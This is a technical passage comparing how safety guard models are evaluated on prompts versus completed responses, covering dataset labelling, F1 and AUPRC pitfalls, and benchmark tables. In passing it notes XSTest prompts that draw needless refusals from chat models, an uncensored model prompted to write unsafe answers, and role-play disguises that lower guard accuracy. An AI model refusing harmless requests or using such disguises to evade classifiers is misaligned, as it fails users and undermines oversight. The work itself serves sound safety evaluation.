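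The separate labels for responses come from the panel of three language models described earlier. Ghosh and colleagues wanted labels like WildGuard's but couldn't use WildGuard itself for licensing reasons, so they tried several combinations of models and chose the one whose verdicts best matched WildGuard's on 2,000 examples. A guard's score on Aegis 2.0's responses therefore partly measures its agreement with WildGuard, which was itself trained largely on labels from GPT-4. Results on Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix are thus not independent evidence, though this doesn't make the labels wrong.

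The original Aegis dataset had no such labels, and its release didn't separate the user's turns from the model's. Although the dataset consisted of conversations, Rao et al. and Liu et al. could use it only as a prompt set.

### Labelling by construction

Of these datasets, UnsafeQA controls the answers most closely. Bassani and Sanchez had many harmful prompts from earlier datasets, but most came without responses. They gave the prompts to an uncensored version of Dolphin with 34 billion parameters and controlled its behaviour with two system prompts, which are standing instructions given to a model before a conversation starts. In one, they asked for unsafe answers. In the other, they told the model that the requests came from malicious users and asked for helpful, pro-social replies, to get useful redirections with few bare refusals.

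The 20 source sets contain 11,090 harmful prompts, exactly half the number of answers in UnsafeQA (22,180). Each prompt therefore seems to have one safe and one unsafe answer, as in the SafeRLHF sample, so a guard can't do well by judging the prompt alone.

Each answer counts as unsafe if the model had the unsafe system prompt, so nobody labelled the answers one by one. The main advantage of this method, called labelling by construction, is its lower cost. Rao and colleagues paid annotators $4,305 in total, mostly to label 1,725 test pairs. At a similar rate per pair, labelling UnsafeQA would have cost around $55,000, and people would have had to read 11,000 harmful answers.

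The disadvantage is that the label records the kind of answer the builders asked for, which may differ from the answer the model gave. A model told to be harmful can misunderstand the request or answer too vaguely to help anyone. The assistant that explained how to make a bath bomb would be labeled unsafe under this method. A guard that correctly passes such an answer is marked wrong. Bassani and Sanchez read a sample and found that the model was "surprisingly good" at producing the intended answers, which is reassuring but doesn't measure how often the labels are wrong.

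Rao and colleagues also instructed their models to comply or refuse, but they checked the responses instead of using the instruction as the label. They had GPT-4 label every response for the training set and moved the ones that didn't match the intended type. For the test set, they had people label each pair as well. This is probably the best compromise for anyone who can afford the labeling, because the instructions produce both kinds of answer and the annotators catch responses that don't follow them.

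A guard could learn to tell UnsafeQA's safe and unsafe answers apart by their tone, and so do well on this dataset without getting any better at detecting harm. One model wrote all the answers in one of two styles, and the safe ones are all supposed to be pro-social. Real harmless answers vary far more, and many are dry, blunt or badly written. Using answers from several models, as WildGuardMix does, makes a guard less likely to rely on tone.

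Dataset construction has since become more ambitious. To build *POLY-GUARD* (a dataset unrelated to the guard model PolyGuard), Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with more than 150 policy documents in eight areas, such as finance, law and education. They used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 specific rules, then had uncensored models write examples that break each one. They also rewrote each unsafe example into a safe one on the same topic. The dataset has over 100,000 items, and each label can be traced to a written rule, which is not true of most older datasets.

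Some of these items are conversations, in which the user's intent emerges over several turns. They are a good test of whether a guard can detect a request the user has hidden. That task is closer to classifying a long prompt than to judging what the assistant said.

### How far annotators agree

Human labels have errors too, and the agreement rates in different papers are hard to compare. Lin and colleagues report 96.11% agreement in their ToxicChat trial, while Ghosh and colleagues report about 74%. ToxicChat's labels look far more reliable, but only 7.2% of the trial messages were toxic. Two people who each labeled 7.2% of the messages toxic at random would agree on 87% of them.

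Kappa corrects for this. It is the share of the possible improvement over chance that annotators achieve, so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the 96.11% is an average over pairs of annotators, ToxicChat's kappa is about 0.71:

(0.961 − 0.866) / (1 − 0.866) ≈ 0.71

For the WildGuardMix test set, Rao and colleagues report kappas of 0.55 for whether the prompt is harmful, 0.72 for whether the response is a refusal, and 0.50 for whether the response is harmful. The last figure is usually read as only moderate agreement, even though the annotators had passed a screening test.

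Markov and colleagues noticed the same problem with raw agreement when they audited their annotators. Violations are so rare that an annotator who missed most of them could still agree with the auditor nearly all the time. So they checked 10 texts per category that annotators had labelled as violations and 10 that the classifier flagged as likely violations, and calculated F1 against the auditor's labels.

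Response harm seems to be the hardest of the three labels to get right. It had the lowest kappa, and when Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's training labels with human votes on 500 items, GPT-4 matched the human vote on 92% of prompt labels and 95% of refusal labels, but only 82% of response labels. The gap in kappa between prompts and responses is too small to mean much by itself, but the ten-point gap in the GPT-4 comparison is stronger evidence. Responses may be harder to label because a request usually shows what the user wants, whereas judging an answer can require knowing whether its instructions would work.

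If the labels are noisy, even an excellent guard will fall short of a perfect score, and small differences between guards' scores on a response set may not show which guard is better. Builders can reduce the noise by dropping disputed items. For *CircleGuardBench*, the guard vendor White Circle had three language models (Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2) judge each response and removed those on which the models disagreed. The remaining labels are cleaner, but the set has lost many borderline cases, which guards are most likely to get wrong in use, so scores on it are probably too high.

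Rao and colleagues removed far less. Three people labeled each item and the majority label was kept, so they dropped only items on which no two annotators agreed, which could happen because "unsure" was an option. They then ran GPT-4 on the test set and rechecked the items where its label differed from the human majority.

### Other languages

Nearly all of these response sets are in English. Bassani and Sanchez translated about 31,000 prompts into each of German, French, Italian and Spanish with an open translation model from Google. Native speakers rated around 100 translations per language, giving them an average of more than four out of five.

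They didn't translate any responses because the translation model handled short prompts well but had trouble with longer texts, as did larger versions of it. For the same reason, they left out a set of long, technical prompts about cyberattacks. Translation is the cheapest way to get a test set in a new language, so this limitation helps explain why multilingual testing began with prompts. Better translation models have probably solved the problem by now, though a translated answer still won't show how a model writes when it answers in German. SEA-SafeguardBench includes responses as well as prompts.

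### How training sets label refusals

How builders obtain responses also affects what guards learn. If harmful answers come from models that comply and safe answers come from models that refuse, refusal wording becomes an almost perfect predictor of the "unharmful" label. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) checked how strong this link is in two widely used training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. GR-Train is the training data for GuardReasoner, a family of guards that reason before giving a verdict.

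| Training set | Refusals of harmful prompts | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 10,651 | 0 |
| GR-Train | 19,750 | 114 (0.6%) |

Most of these labels are surely correct, but WildGuardMix has no training examples of a partial refusal that is also harmful.

Its construction suggests two possible reasons. First, the partial refusals that Rao and colleagues included are harmless by design, because they asked GPT-4 to write responses that complete the harmless tasks and decline the harmful one. Second, their questions to GPT-4 cover harm only if the response isn't a refusal. If they used the same questions to label the training data, no refusal could have been labeled harmful, whatever it contained.

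Feng and colleagues find that guard models trained on data like this rely too much on refusal wording when they judge whether a response is harmful.

Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 safe responses to harmful prompts, which Ghosh and colleagues generated with Gemma-2-27B. Many go beyond a bare refusal by offering another kind of help, explaining what could go wrong, providing educational information or steering the conversation towards a safer topic. This variety makes refusal wording a less reliable sign of safety for a guard trained on them. The set still has few harmful responses that contain a refusal, unless Mistral happened to write some.

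Ghosh and colleagues trained guards with and without the added responses, using three versions of the guard's instructions. On XSTest-Response, the added responses raised F1 by 3 to 10 points with all three versions. On the WildGuardMix test responses, the change ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.7. The gain may be larger on XSTest-Response because its prompts often draw unnecessary refusals and cautious, roundabout answers.

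## What the scores measure

On the WildGuardMix test set, Rao and colleagues report an F1 of 0.889 for WildGuard's verdicts on prompts and 0.754 for its verdicts on responses. F1 depends on the share of items that are harmful, and that share is much lower among the responses than among the prompts. Some or all of the 0.135 gap may come from this difference rather than from WildGuard being worse at judging responses.

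### F1 and the base rate

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A guard that flags only one item out of thousands, and does so correctly, has perfect precision but almost no recall, so its F1 is close to zero.

Recall depends only on the harmful items in a test set, and the false-positive rate depends only on the unharmful ones. Adding unharmful items of the same kind therefore changes neither, but it lowers precision because it produces more false alarms for the same number of correct flags.

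Let π be the base rate, meaning the share of items labelled harmful, and let f be the false-positive rate. The guard correctly flags a share πR of the whole set and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)f, which gives:

P = πR / [πR + (1 − π)f]

F1 = 2πR / [πR + (1 − π)f + π]

The table applies these formulas to an invented guard with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The last column is the F1 of a program that flags everything, which is 2π / (1 + π).

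| Base rate | Precision | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 44% (WildGuardMix test prompts) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| 17% (WildGuardMix test responses) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| 7% (full ToxicChat test set) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

The guard is equally good in every row, but its score is nearly 8 points lower on the responses to the WildGuardMix prompts than on the prompts themselves, and 22 points lower on ToxicChat than on a balanced set.

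WildGuard's F1 on prompts isn't enough to determine how much of its own 13.5-point gap comes from the base rate, because many combinations of recall and false-positive rate give an F1 of 0.889. The next table shows what F1 would be on the responses for four of these combinations if the guard's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

| Recall | False-positive rate | F1 on prompts (44% harmful) | F1 on responses (17% harmful) |
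|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 85% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 15% | 0.89 | 0.71 |

WildGuard's F1 score on responses is 0.754, almost exactly the score predicted in the third row for a guard that is equally good at both tasks. But the two F1 scores alone aren't enough to determine which row WildGuard belongs in. If it belongs in the first row, the base rate explains none of the gap between the scores, and if it belongs in the last, WildGuard is better at responses than at prompts.

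With a published false-positive rate, F1 can be recalculated for a different share of harmful examples. Tasawong and colleagues give this rate next to each F1 in SEA-SafeguardBench, whose general subset has 600 exchanges with 349 harmful prompts and 251 harmful responses. On the English version, Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 of 0.841 on prompts and 0.795 on responses, with false-positive rates of 12.0% and 7.4%. These figures imply recall of 79% and 73%. If half the prompts and half the responses were harmful, the F1 scores would be 0.826 and 0.808, reducing the gap from 4.6 points to 1.8. The model also raises fewer false alarms on responses, so part of the remaining gap may only mean that it flags responses less readily.

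This correction assumes that the extra items would be about as hard as the existing ones. It can put two scores on the same base rate, but scores on XSTest still wouldn't be comparable with scores on a sample of ordinary messages, because XSTest's safe prompts are meant to fool classifiers.

### The area under the precision-recall curve

F1 describes a guard at one threshold. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers all of them. To calculate it, sort the items from the highest score to the lowest and lower the threshold one step at a time. Each step k gives a recall R(k) and a precision P(k). A common version of the area adds up the precision at each step, weighted by how much recall has grown:

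AUPRC = Σ [R(k) − R(k − 1)] × P(k)

Suppose four items score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the first and third are harmful. A threshold of 0.9 catches half the harmful items at a precision of 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 adds a false alarm and no recall, so it adds nothing to the area under the precision-recall curve. Lowering it to 0.6 catches the other harmful item at a precision of 2/3. The area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83.

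AUPRC also depends on the base rate, π. If a guard assigned its scores at random, its precision would be about π at every threshold, so its AUPRC would be about π too. An AUPRC of 0.6 is therefore impressive if 10% of the items are harmful but poor if 55% are.

### The dispute over metrics

Inan and colleagues and Markov and colleagues both used AUPRC. For GuardBench, Bassani and Sanchez instead chose F1, or recall for datasets with only harmful items. They found that AUPRC overemphasizes precision at the expense of recall, which hides important differences between models. F1 is also more convenient for closed models, because it doesn't need probabilities.

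Tasawong and colleagues made AUPRC their main metric because it doesn't depend on a threshold. They argue that the usual threshold of 0.5 is often a bad choice, and that a score calculated at that threshold can make a guard look much worse than it is.

A small calculation supports Bassani and Sanchez's complaint. If a guard gives only a yes or a no, its curve has just two steps. The first covers the flagged items, at precision P, and the second covers everything else, at precision π. The area is then:

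AUPRC = RP + (1 − R)π

Suppose Guard A has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 on a balanced test set, and Guard B has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. Both have an F1 of 0.72, but A has an AUPRC of 0.74 and B only 0.59. AUPRC favours the more precise guard, and an operator who mainly fears missed harm might object to that. But B wrongly flags 60% of the unharmful items and A only 7%, so plenty of operators would say that A is the better guard and that the tie in F1 is misleading.

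AUPRC also depends on the base rate. For the invented guard with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the same formula gives an AUPRC of 0.90 on a balanced set, 0.72 when 17% of items are harmful and 0.52 when 7% are, a steeper fall than in F1.

Tasawong and colleagues' argument also holds for this guard if it outputs probabilities. If its developer halved every probability, the items would stay in the same order, so AUPRC would not change. But no score could exceed the usual threshold of 0.5, so the guard would flag nothing and its F1 would be zero. An operator could quickly fix this by lowering the threshold.

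Something similar happens with real guards. Tasawong and colleagues had native speakers write equal numbers of safe and harmful prompts about topics specific to their countries. On the English versions, the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma has an average F1 of only 0.225, which suggests that it catches roughly one harmful prompt in eight. Its AUPRC is 0.958. The model ranks nearly all the harmful prompts above the safe ones, but gives most of the harmful ones a score below 0.5.

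Two models can also have similar F1 scores but very different false-alarm rates when most of a test set is harmful. On the general English prompts, 58% of which are harmful, Gemma 3 27B (a general-purpose model that Tasawong and colleagues instructed to moderate) has an F1 of 0.846, and Llama Guard 3 8B has 0.841. But Gemma wrongly flags 44% of the safe prompts, while Llama Guard wrongly flags 12%. Their AUPRC scores differ more, at 0.893 for Gemma and 0.939 for Llama Guard. If only 7% of the prompts were harmful, as in ToxicChat, the same recall and false-positive rates would give F1 scores of about 0.25 for Gemma and 0.47 for Llama Guard.

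### Why F1 peaks at a low threshold

When Tasawong and colleagues varied the threshold, F1 peaked at around 0.1 for both ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, and fell as the threshold rose further. The threshold had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which tended to flag too much at any setting.

Part of this follows from the definition of F1, which is twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of flags plus the number of harmful items. Flagging one more item adds 1 to the bottom of that fraction. If the item has a probability p of being harmful, it adds 2p to the top, on average. The extra flag therefore raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, or:

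p > F1 / 2

A guard with accurate probabilities and a best F1 of 0.8 should flag everything above 0.4. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold for such a guard is never above 0.5, and it is lower on harder test sets.

This can't explain a peak at 0.1, though. If a guard's probabilities were accurate, a best threshold of 0.1 would mean a best F1 of 0.2, but these two guards score 0.686 and 0.841 on the general English prompts even at the usual threshold. More likely, they give many harmful items probabilities that are far too low, which is a calibration error.

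An operator with labelled examples of its own traffic can correct for this by choosing a better threshold. It shouldn't choose the threshold with the best F1 on a test set and then report that F1, because the score would be too high. An operator without labelled examples will probably keep the default threshold, so the lower F1 is the more accurate figure for that operator.

### Guards with only a few score levels

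AUPRC can be very misleading for services that don't return probabilities. Google Model Armor, a commercial filter, returns one of four levels, which Tasawong and colleagues converted into numbers between 0 and 1. They asked GPT-4o to write content that might break local norms in seven countries, and tested the guards on its responses. On the English responses, Model Armor flagged almost nothing and had an average F1 of 0.005. Yet its AUPRC was 0.694, the second highest of the 20 models tested on responses.

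The cause appears to be the way the area was calculated. If a filter gives every response the same level, the step-by-step sum above gives an AUPRC of π. Another common method joins the points of the curve with straight lines, starting from a precision of 1 at zero recall. For the same filter, that method gives (1 + π) / 2. In the Philippine set, 26% of the responses count as harmful, so this formula gives 0.63. Tasawong and colleagues report 0.630 for Model Armor. Their figures for Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam fit the formula equally well.

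Model Armor's high score on these responses is therefore almost entirely an artefact. Bassani and Sanchez's choice of F1 looks sensible for services like this. For guards that output a full range of probabilities, AUPRC better indicates how well a model could do with a suitable threshold. Neither metric replaces reporting recall and false-positive rate at the threshold a product will use.

### How results are averaged

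"Macro-averaged F1" usually means the mean of two F1 scores, one calculated with "harmful" as the class to find and the other with "unharmful". At a base rate of 7%, the invented guard has an ordinary F1 of 0.70 on the harmful class and an F1 of 0.97 on the unharmful class. Its macro-averaged F1 is therefore 0.84, which hides most of the drop because it includes the easy majority class.

Zaratiana and colleagues describe all their results as macro-averaged F1, but at least some of them must be ordinary F1. They report scores between 0.84 and 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, which has no unharmful prompts. A guard that missed one prompt there would have an F1 of zero on the unharmful class, so its macro average couldn't exceed 0.5. Their scores for WildGuard also match the ordinary F1 scores published by Rao and colleagues on every test set the two papers share. "Macro" may refer to the average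 over datasets.

Rao and colleagues give every dataset equal weight in their average, so the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests count as much as the 2,853 in ToxicChat. The table shows how WildGuard's results change when datasets are weighted by size instead. It leaves out the original Aegis set.

| | Equal weights | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Four prompt sets (ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench) | 0.853 | 0.732 |
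| Four response sets (HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest-Response) | 0.824 | 0.787 |

WildGuard's average score is 3 points higher on prompts than on responses when every dataset counts equally, but more than 5 points higher on responses when datasets are weighted by size. Both methods are reasonable. Equal weights stop one big dataset from dominating the average, while weighting by size stops a set of only a hundred easy prompts from inflating it.

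The choice of datasets has a similar effect. Zaratiana and colleagues replaced ToxicChat with the WildGuardMix test prompts, and the original Aegis with Aegis 2.0. This raised WildGuard's average on prompts from 0.861 to 0.880, while its average on responses stayed at 0.824. The same model's apparent advantage on prompts over responses therefore grew from 3.7 points to 5.6.

Bassani and Sanchez also merge their English prompt sets into a pool in which about 61% of the prompts are unsafe. Llama Guard has an F1 of 0.816 on the pool and 0.561 on the ToxicChat messages inside it. Pooling gives every prompt equal weight, but it creates a base rate that no individual dataset had.

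### What to do with ambiguous items

Calculating any of these scores requires deciding how to count ambiguous items. SEA-SafeguardBench counts "sensitive" prompts as safe but "sensitive" responses as harmful, which lowers the base rate of harmful prompts and raises that of harmful responses.

Tasawong and colleagues also report results without the sensitive items. These are the averages for Llama Guard 3 8B on the English version of the set that tests local norms:

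| | Prompts: harmful | Prompts: F1 | Prompts: AUPRC | Responses: harmful | Responses: F1 | Responses: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive prompts safe, sensitive responses harmful | 22% | 0.494 | 0.567 | 39% | 0.212 | 0.671 |
| Sensitive items left out | 47% | 0.645 | 0.899 | 9% | 0.435 | 0.576 |

The guard's AUPRC is 10 points higher for responses in the first row and 32 points higher for prompts in the second. It classifies the remaining items identically.

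Leaving out the sensitive responses doubles F1 but lowers AUPRC. F1 rises because the guard had missed most of those responses, which no longer count as errors. AUPRC falls because so few harmful responses are left. But random scores would get an AUPRC of about 0.39 in the first row and 0.09 in the second, so the lower AUPRC is arguably the better result.

Tasawong and colleagues consider the results without sensitive items less significant, since handling those items is the main challenge in cultural safety. That is a fair reason to keep them in the benchmark, but a weaker reason to convert them to "safe" or "harmful", because the score then partly measures whether a guard's policy on ambiguous cases matches the benchmark's. They expected guards to give these items middling probabilities, but the three models they examined often gave very high or very low ones. As a result, many sensitive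 items become confident successes or confident mistakes, whether the benchmark counts them as safe or harmful.

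## Accuracy on prompts and on completed exchanges

The WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 test sets label both the prompt and the response in the same exchanges. Guard models have lower F1 scores on responses than on prompts in WildGuardMix, but several do at least as well on responses in Aegis 2.0.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), in which the Qwen team compares its guard models with earlier ones. Strict mode counts Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe.

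| Guard | WildGuardMix prompts | WildGuardMix responses | Aegis 2.0 prompts | Aegis 2.0 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76.4 | 69.5 | 76.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 73.0 | 66.4 | 70.6 | 63.7 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 75.4 | 80.7 | 83.2 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 81.6 | 77.5 | 86.8 | 87.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 88.1 | 77.9 | 86.3 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 88.9 | 78.9 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
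| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 85.6 | 77.3 | 82.5 | 86.4 |

The labelling of Aegis 2.0 probably narrows the gap, because some of its prompt labels depend on a response that the guard isn't given. Its response labels are biased towards WildGuard's classifications, so WildGuard's score of 83.2 is probably too high. NVIDIA also trained the Nemotron guard on Aegis 2.0. The separate human labels in WildGuardMix are better evidence.

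Results also depend on whether the guard sees the prompt when it judges the response. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents each Aegis 2.0 response without its prompt, and reports scores of 86 on prompts and 83 on responses for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. It reports 84 and 82 for the smaller SingGuard-2B.

### Misses and false alarms

Feng and colleagues report both recall and F1 for the WildGuardMix responses. They left out 37 exchanges with a missing label, so their version has 282 harmful responses and 1,406 unharmful ones. The other columns in the table can be calculated from these totals, F1 and recall.

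| Guard | F1 | Recall | Precision | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 75.9 | 67.4 | 86.8 | 92 | 29 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 78.4 | 74.1 | 83.3 | 73 | 42 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 79.3 | 75.5 | 83.5 | 69 | 42 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 74.0 | 71.3 | 77.0 | 81 | 60 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 73.4 | 64.9 | 84.3 | 99 | 34 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.1 | 62.4 | 82.6 | 106 | 37 |
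| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 76.3 | 76.6 | 76.1 | 66 | 68 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 79.0 | 81.2 | 76.8 | 53 | 69 |

Most of these guards have more misses than false alarms. WildGuard, for example, misses a third of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of the unharmful ones. Qwen3Guard in strict mode is the exception, as expected, because it is set to flag doubtful cases.

These figures also help settle how much of the gap between the two tasks comes from the lower base rate among responses. If 44% of the responses were harmful, as with the prompts, and each guard kept its recall and false-positive rate, the F1 scores on responses would be:

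- 75.3 for Llama Guard 3, about 1 point below its score on prompts
- 80.6 for Nemotron Safety Guard V2, also about 1 point below
- 86.6 for Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode, about 2 points below
- 79.3 for WildGuard, nearly 10 points below

For three of these four guards, the base rate accounts for most of the gap, but WildGuard really is worse at judging responses, at least on this test set and at its default threshold.

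In their 2024 study of calibration, Liu and colleagues measured similar error rates for Llama Guard 3 on prompts and responses from the same test set. It missed 34.9% of harmful prompts and 35.6% of harmful responses, and wrongly flagged 4.4% of unharmful prompts and 3.5% of unharmful responses. Llama Guard 2 had slightly lower rates of both types of error on responses than on prompts. The original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of harmful prompts and 67.3% of harmful responses.

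The balance of errors changes on Aegis 2.0, where Feng and colleagues count 394 harmful responses. WildGuard misses 60 of them and raises 73 false alarms, while GuardReasoner 8B misses 33 and raises 139. Llama Guard 3's errors are still mostly misses, with 194 misses and 29 false alarms. A guard can therefore look too lenient on one set of responses and too strict on another. Operators would need to test a guard on their own traffic to find out which applies.

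### Newer guards

In *RealGuard*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of guards on the WildGuardMix test set and other public sets. Their own guard, RealGuard, and the earlier CoLaGuard both reason before giving a verdict, but in the model's internal states instead of in written text. Roblox Guard 1.0, a 2025 guard, gives its verdict directly.

The averages in the table cover six prompt sets and five response sets, weighted by size.

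| Guard | WildGuardMix F1: prompts | WildGuardMix F1: responses | Prompt average: F1 | Prompt average: recall | Response average: F1 | Response average: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 74.1 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 64.4 | 52.5 |
| WildGuard | 88.0 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 90.5 | 77.9 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 89.7 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 94.9 | 81.3 | 83.0 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.5 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 90.8 | 79.1 | 80.7 |
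| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 85.3 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.6 | 81.4 | 86.3 |
| CoLaGuard 8B | 89.9 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 88.4 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| RealGuard 8B | 88.3 | 77.5 | 82.8 | 88.3 | 81.6 | 83.0 |

Scores on the WildGuardMix test set have risen slowly. In 2024, the best scores in Rao and colleagues' comparison were 88.9 on prompts, from WildGuard, and 77.3 on responses, from GPT-4. The best scores in the 2026 table are 89.9 on prompts and 80.8 on responses. Noisy labels may be lowering the response scores.

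On a single test set, F1 is higher than recall exactly when misses outnumber false alarms. This is only a rough guide for averages, but the pattern in the table is clear. On prompts, every guard except Llama Guard 4 has a recall well above its F1, so false alarms outnumber misses. On responses, most of the errors WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 make are misses, while the other guards are closer to an even balance of misses and false alarms.

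### How much the definition of harm matters

ToxicChat and the OpenAI Moderation set make up 65% of the weight in those prompt averages, and both have fairly lenient labels. Many of the "false alarms" on prompts may therefore be disagreements about policy. Comparing Qwen3Guard's two modes can show how much this matters, because they differ only in how they treat doubtful cases.

| Test set | Strict F1 | Loose F1 |
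|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Original Aegis (prompts) | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| SafeRLHF (responses) | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| BeaverTails (responses) | 86.6 | 85.5 |
| XSTest-Response (responses) | 92.1 | 93.7 |

The mode changes F1 by 12 to 15 points on these prompt sets, but by no more than about 6 points on any of the response sets the Qwen team used. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* suggests this is because some datasets allow borderline prompts on the assumption that the response model will answer safely, while others block them. A completed exchange leaves less room for disagreement because it includes the actual answer.

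An operator who picks a guard with a slightly different policy from its own will probably notice the mismatch more on prompts than on responses. F1 doesn't measure this advantage of judging completed exchanges.

The choice of mode also affects the published averages. The Qwen team reports 90.0 on prompts and 83.9 on responses for the 8-billion-parameter model, but these figures use whichever mode scored better on each test set. An operator has to choose one mode before knowing the labels. Using strict mode throughout gives 86.2 and 83.6, which cuts the gap between prompts and responses from about 6 points to under 3.

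### When the answer makes the case easier

XSTest and XSTest-Response share their prompts, so they offer another comparison of the two tasks, but they aren't exactly matched. Rao and colleagues sampled the responses at random and removed some on which annotators disagreed. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on both sets for a range of guards, including two older versions of IBM's Granite Guardian.

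| Guard | XSTest prompts: F1 | XSTest-Response: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 79.9 | 79.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 85.5 | 90.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.4 | 90.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 83.4 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 90.8 | 92.1 |
| WildGuard | 94.6 | 94.7 |

All but one of these guards score higher on responses than on prompts, even though a smaller share of the responses is harmful, which makes a high score harder to reach. Seeing the answer plausibly helps, because many of XSTest's prompts only sound dangerous and a harmless answer makes that obvious.

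Disguised requests have a different effect. Rao and colleagues split the WildGuardMix test set into plain prompts and adversarial ones, which disguise a request with tricks such as role play.

| Model | Plain prompts: F1 | Adversarial prompts: F1 | Responses to plain prompts: F1 | Responses to adversarial prompts: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 91.7 | 85.5 | 81.5 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4 | 93.4 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 73.6 |
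| Llama Guard 2 | 85.6 | 46.1 | 78.2 | 47.9 |
| MD-Judge | n/a | n/a | 85.0 | 67.7 |

Responses to adversarial prompts are hard for all four to classify. A harmful answer often continues the prompt's story or role play, so the harm may still be disguised. Part of the drop in scores could also come from a lower share of harmful responses in the adversarial half. Llama Guard 2 scores about the same on adversarial prompts and on the responses to them, which suggests that its main problem is the disguise itself.

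### Accuracy depends on who wrote the response

Unlike a prompt classifier's score, a response classifier's score depends on which response model a product uses. In 2024, Liu and colleagues took responses to adversarial prompts from the HarmBench project and grouped them by the model that generated them. They kept ten models, with 33 to 69 responses each. The table shows three of the ten, along with the unweighted mean of all ten F1 scores.

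| Guard | Llama 2's responses | Koala's responses | Zephyr's responses | Mean of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.4 | 74.6 | 72.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0 | 77.5 | 87.7 | 79.9 |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive) | 31.2 | 69.9 | 89.3 | 68.0 |
| MD-Judge | 55.6 | 75.3 | 92.6 | 77.0 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 80.0 | 92.8 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 81.6 | 94.5 | 87.4 |

Eight of the nine guards in the study score lowest on Llama 2's responses. Meta gave Llama 2 heavy safety training, so its responses probably include few harmful ones, in which case a few verdicts can change F1 a lot. An F1 of 44.4 could come from as few as two correct flags and five mistakes. Llama Guard's probabilities were also closer to its accuracy on Llama 2's responses than on any other model's. This is easier to explain if most of the responses were easy refusals than if Llama 2's writing was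 especially hard to classify.

Liu and colleagues attribute the variation partly to training data. Meta trained Llama Guard on responses from internal Llama models, and NVIDIA trained the Aegis guards on responses from Mistral. WildGuard and the two HarmBench guards, which have the three highest means, were trained on responses from a wider mix of models. The HarmBench guards have an advantage on this dataset because their developers used it while building them. WildGuard is better evidence for the claim, since its scores vary by only 14.5 points across the ten models, compared with 58.1 for the defensive Aegis-Guard. But its developers also trained it on adversarial prompts, so the variety of response models may not fully explain its results.

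A newer pilot study suggests a larger problem. In *ReasoningShield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three safety experts label 800 answers from four reasoning models, about half of them unsafe. They separately labelled 800 reasoning traces, the working that these models write before an answer. The table gives F1 on answers and then on traces for three of the models.

| Moderation tool | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 3 |
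|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 29.5 / 13.1 | 29.7 / 29.5 | 56.9 / 44.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.3 / 23.0 | 34.9 / 18.9 | 44.7 / 29.3 |
| WildGuard | 53.9 / 21.4 | 65.3 / 52.7 | 67.3 / 53.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 21.3 / 3.5 | 43.6 / 37.1 | 57.9 / 52.3 |

These scores are very poor. On a balanced set, flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7, and only WildGuard on Grok 3's answers scores higher. The low scores must come mainly from missed unsafe answers. If at least half of Llama Guard 4's flags on Claude's answers were correct, it missed between 59% and 71% of the unsafe answers.

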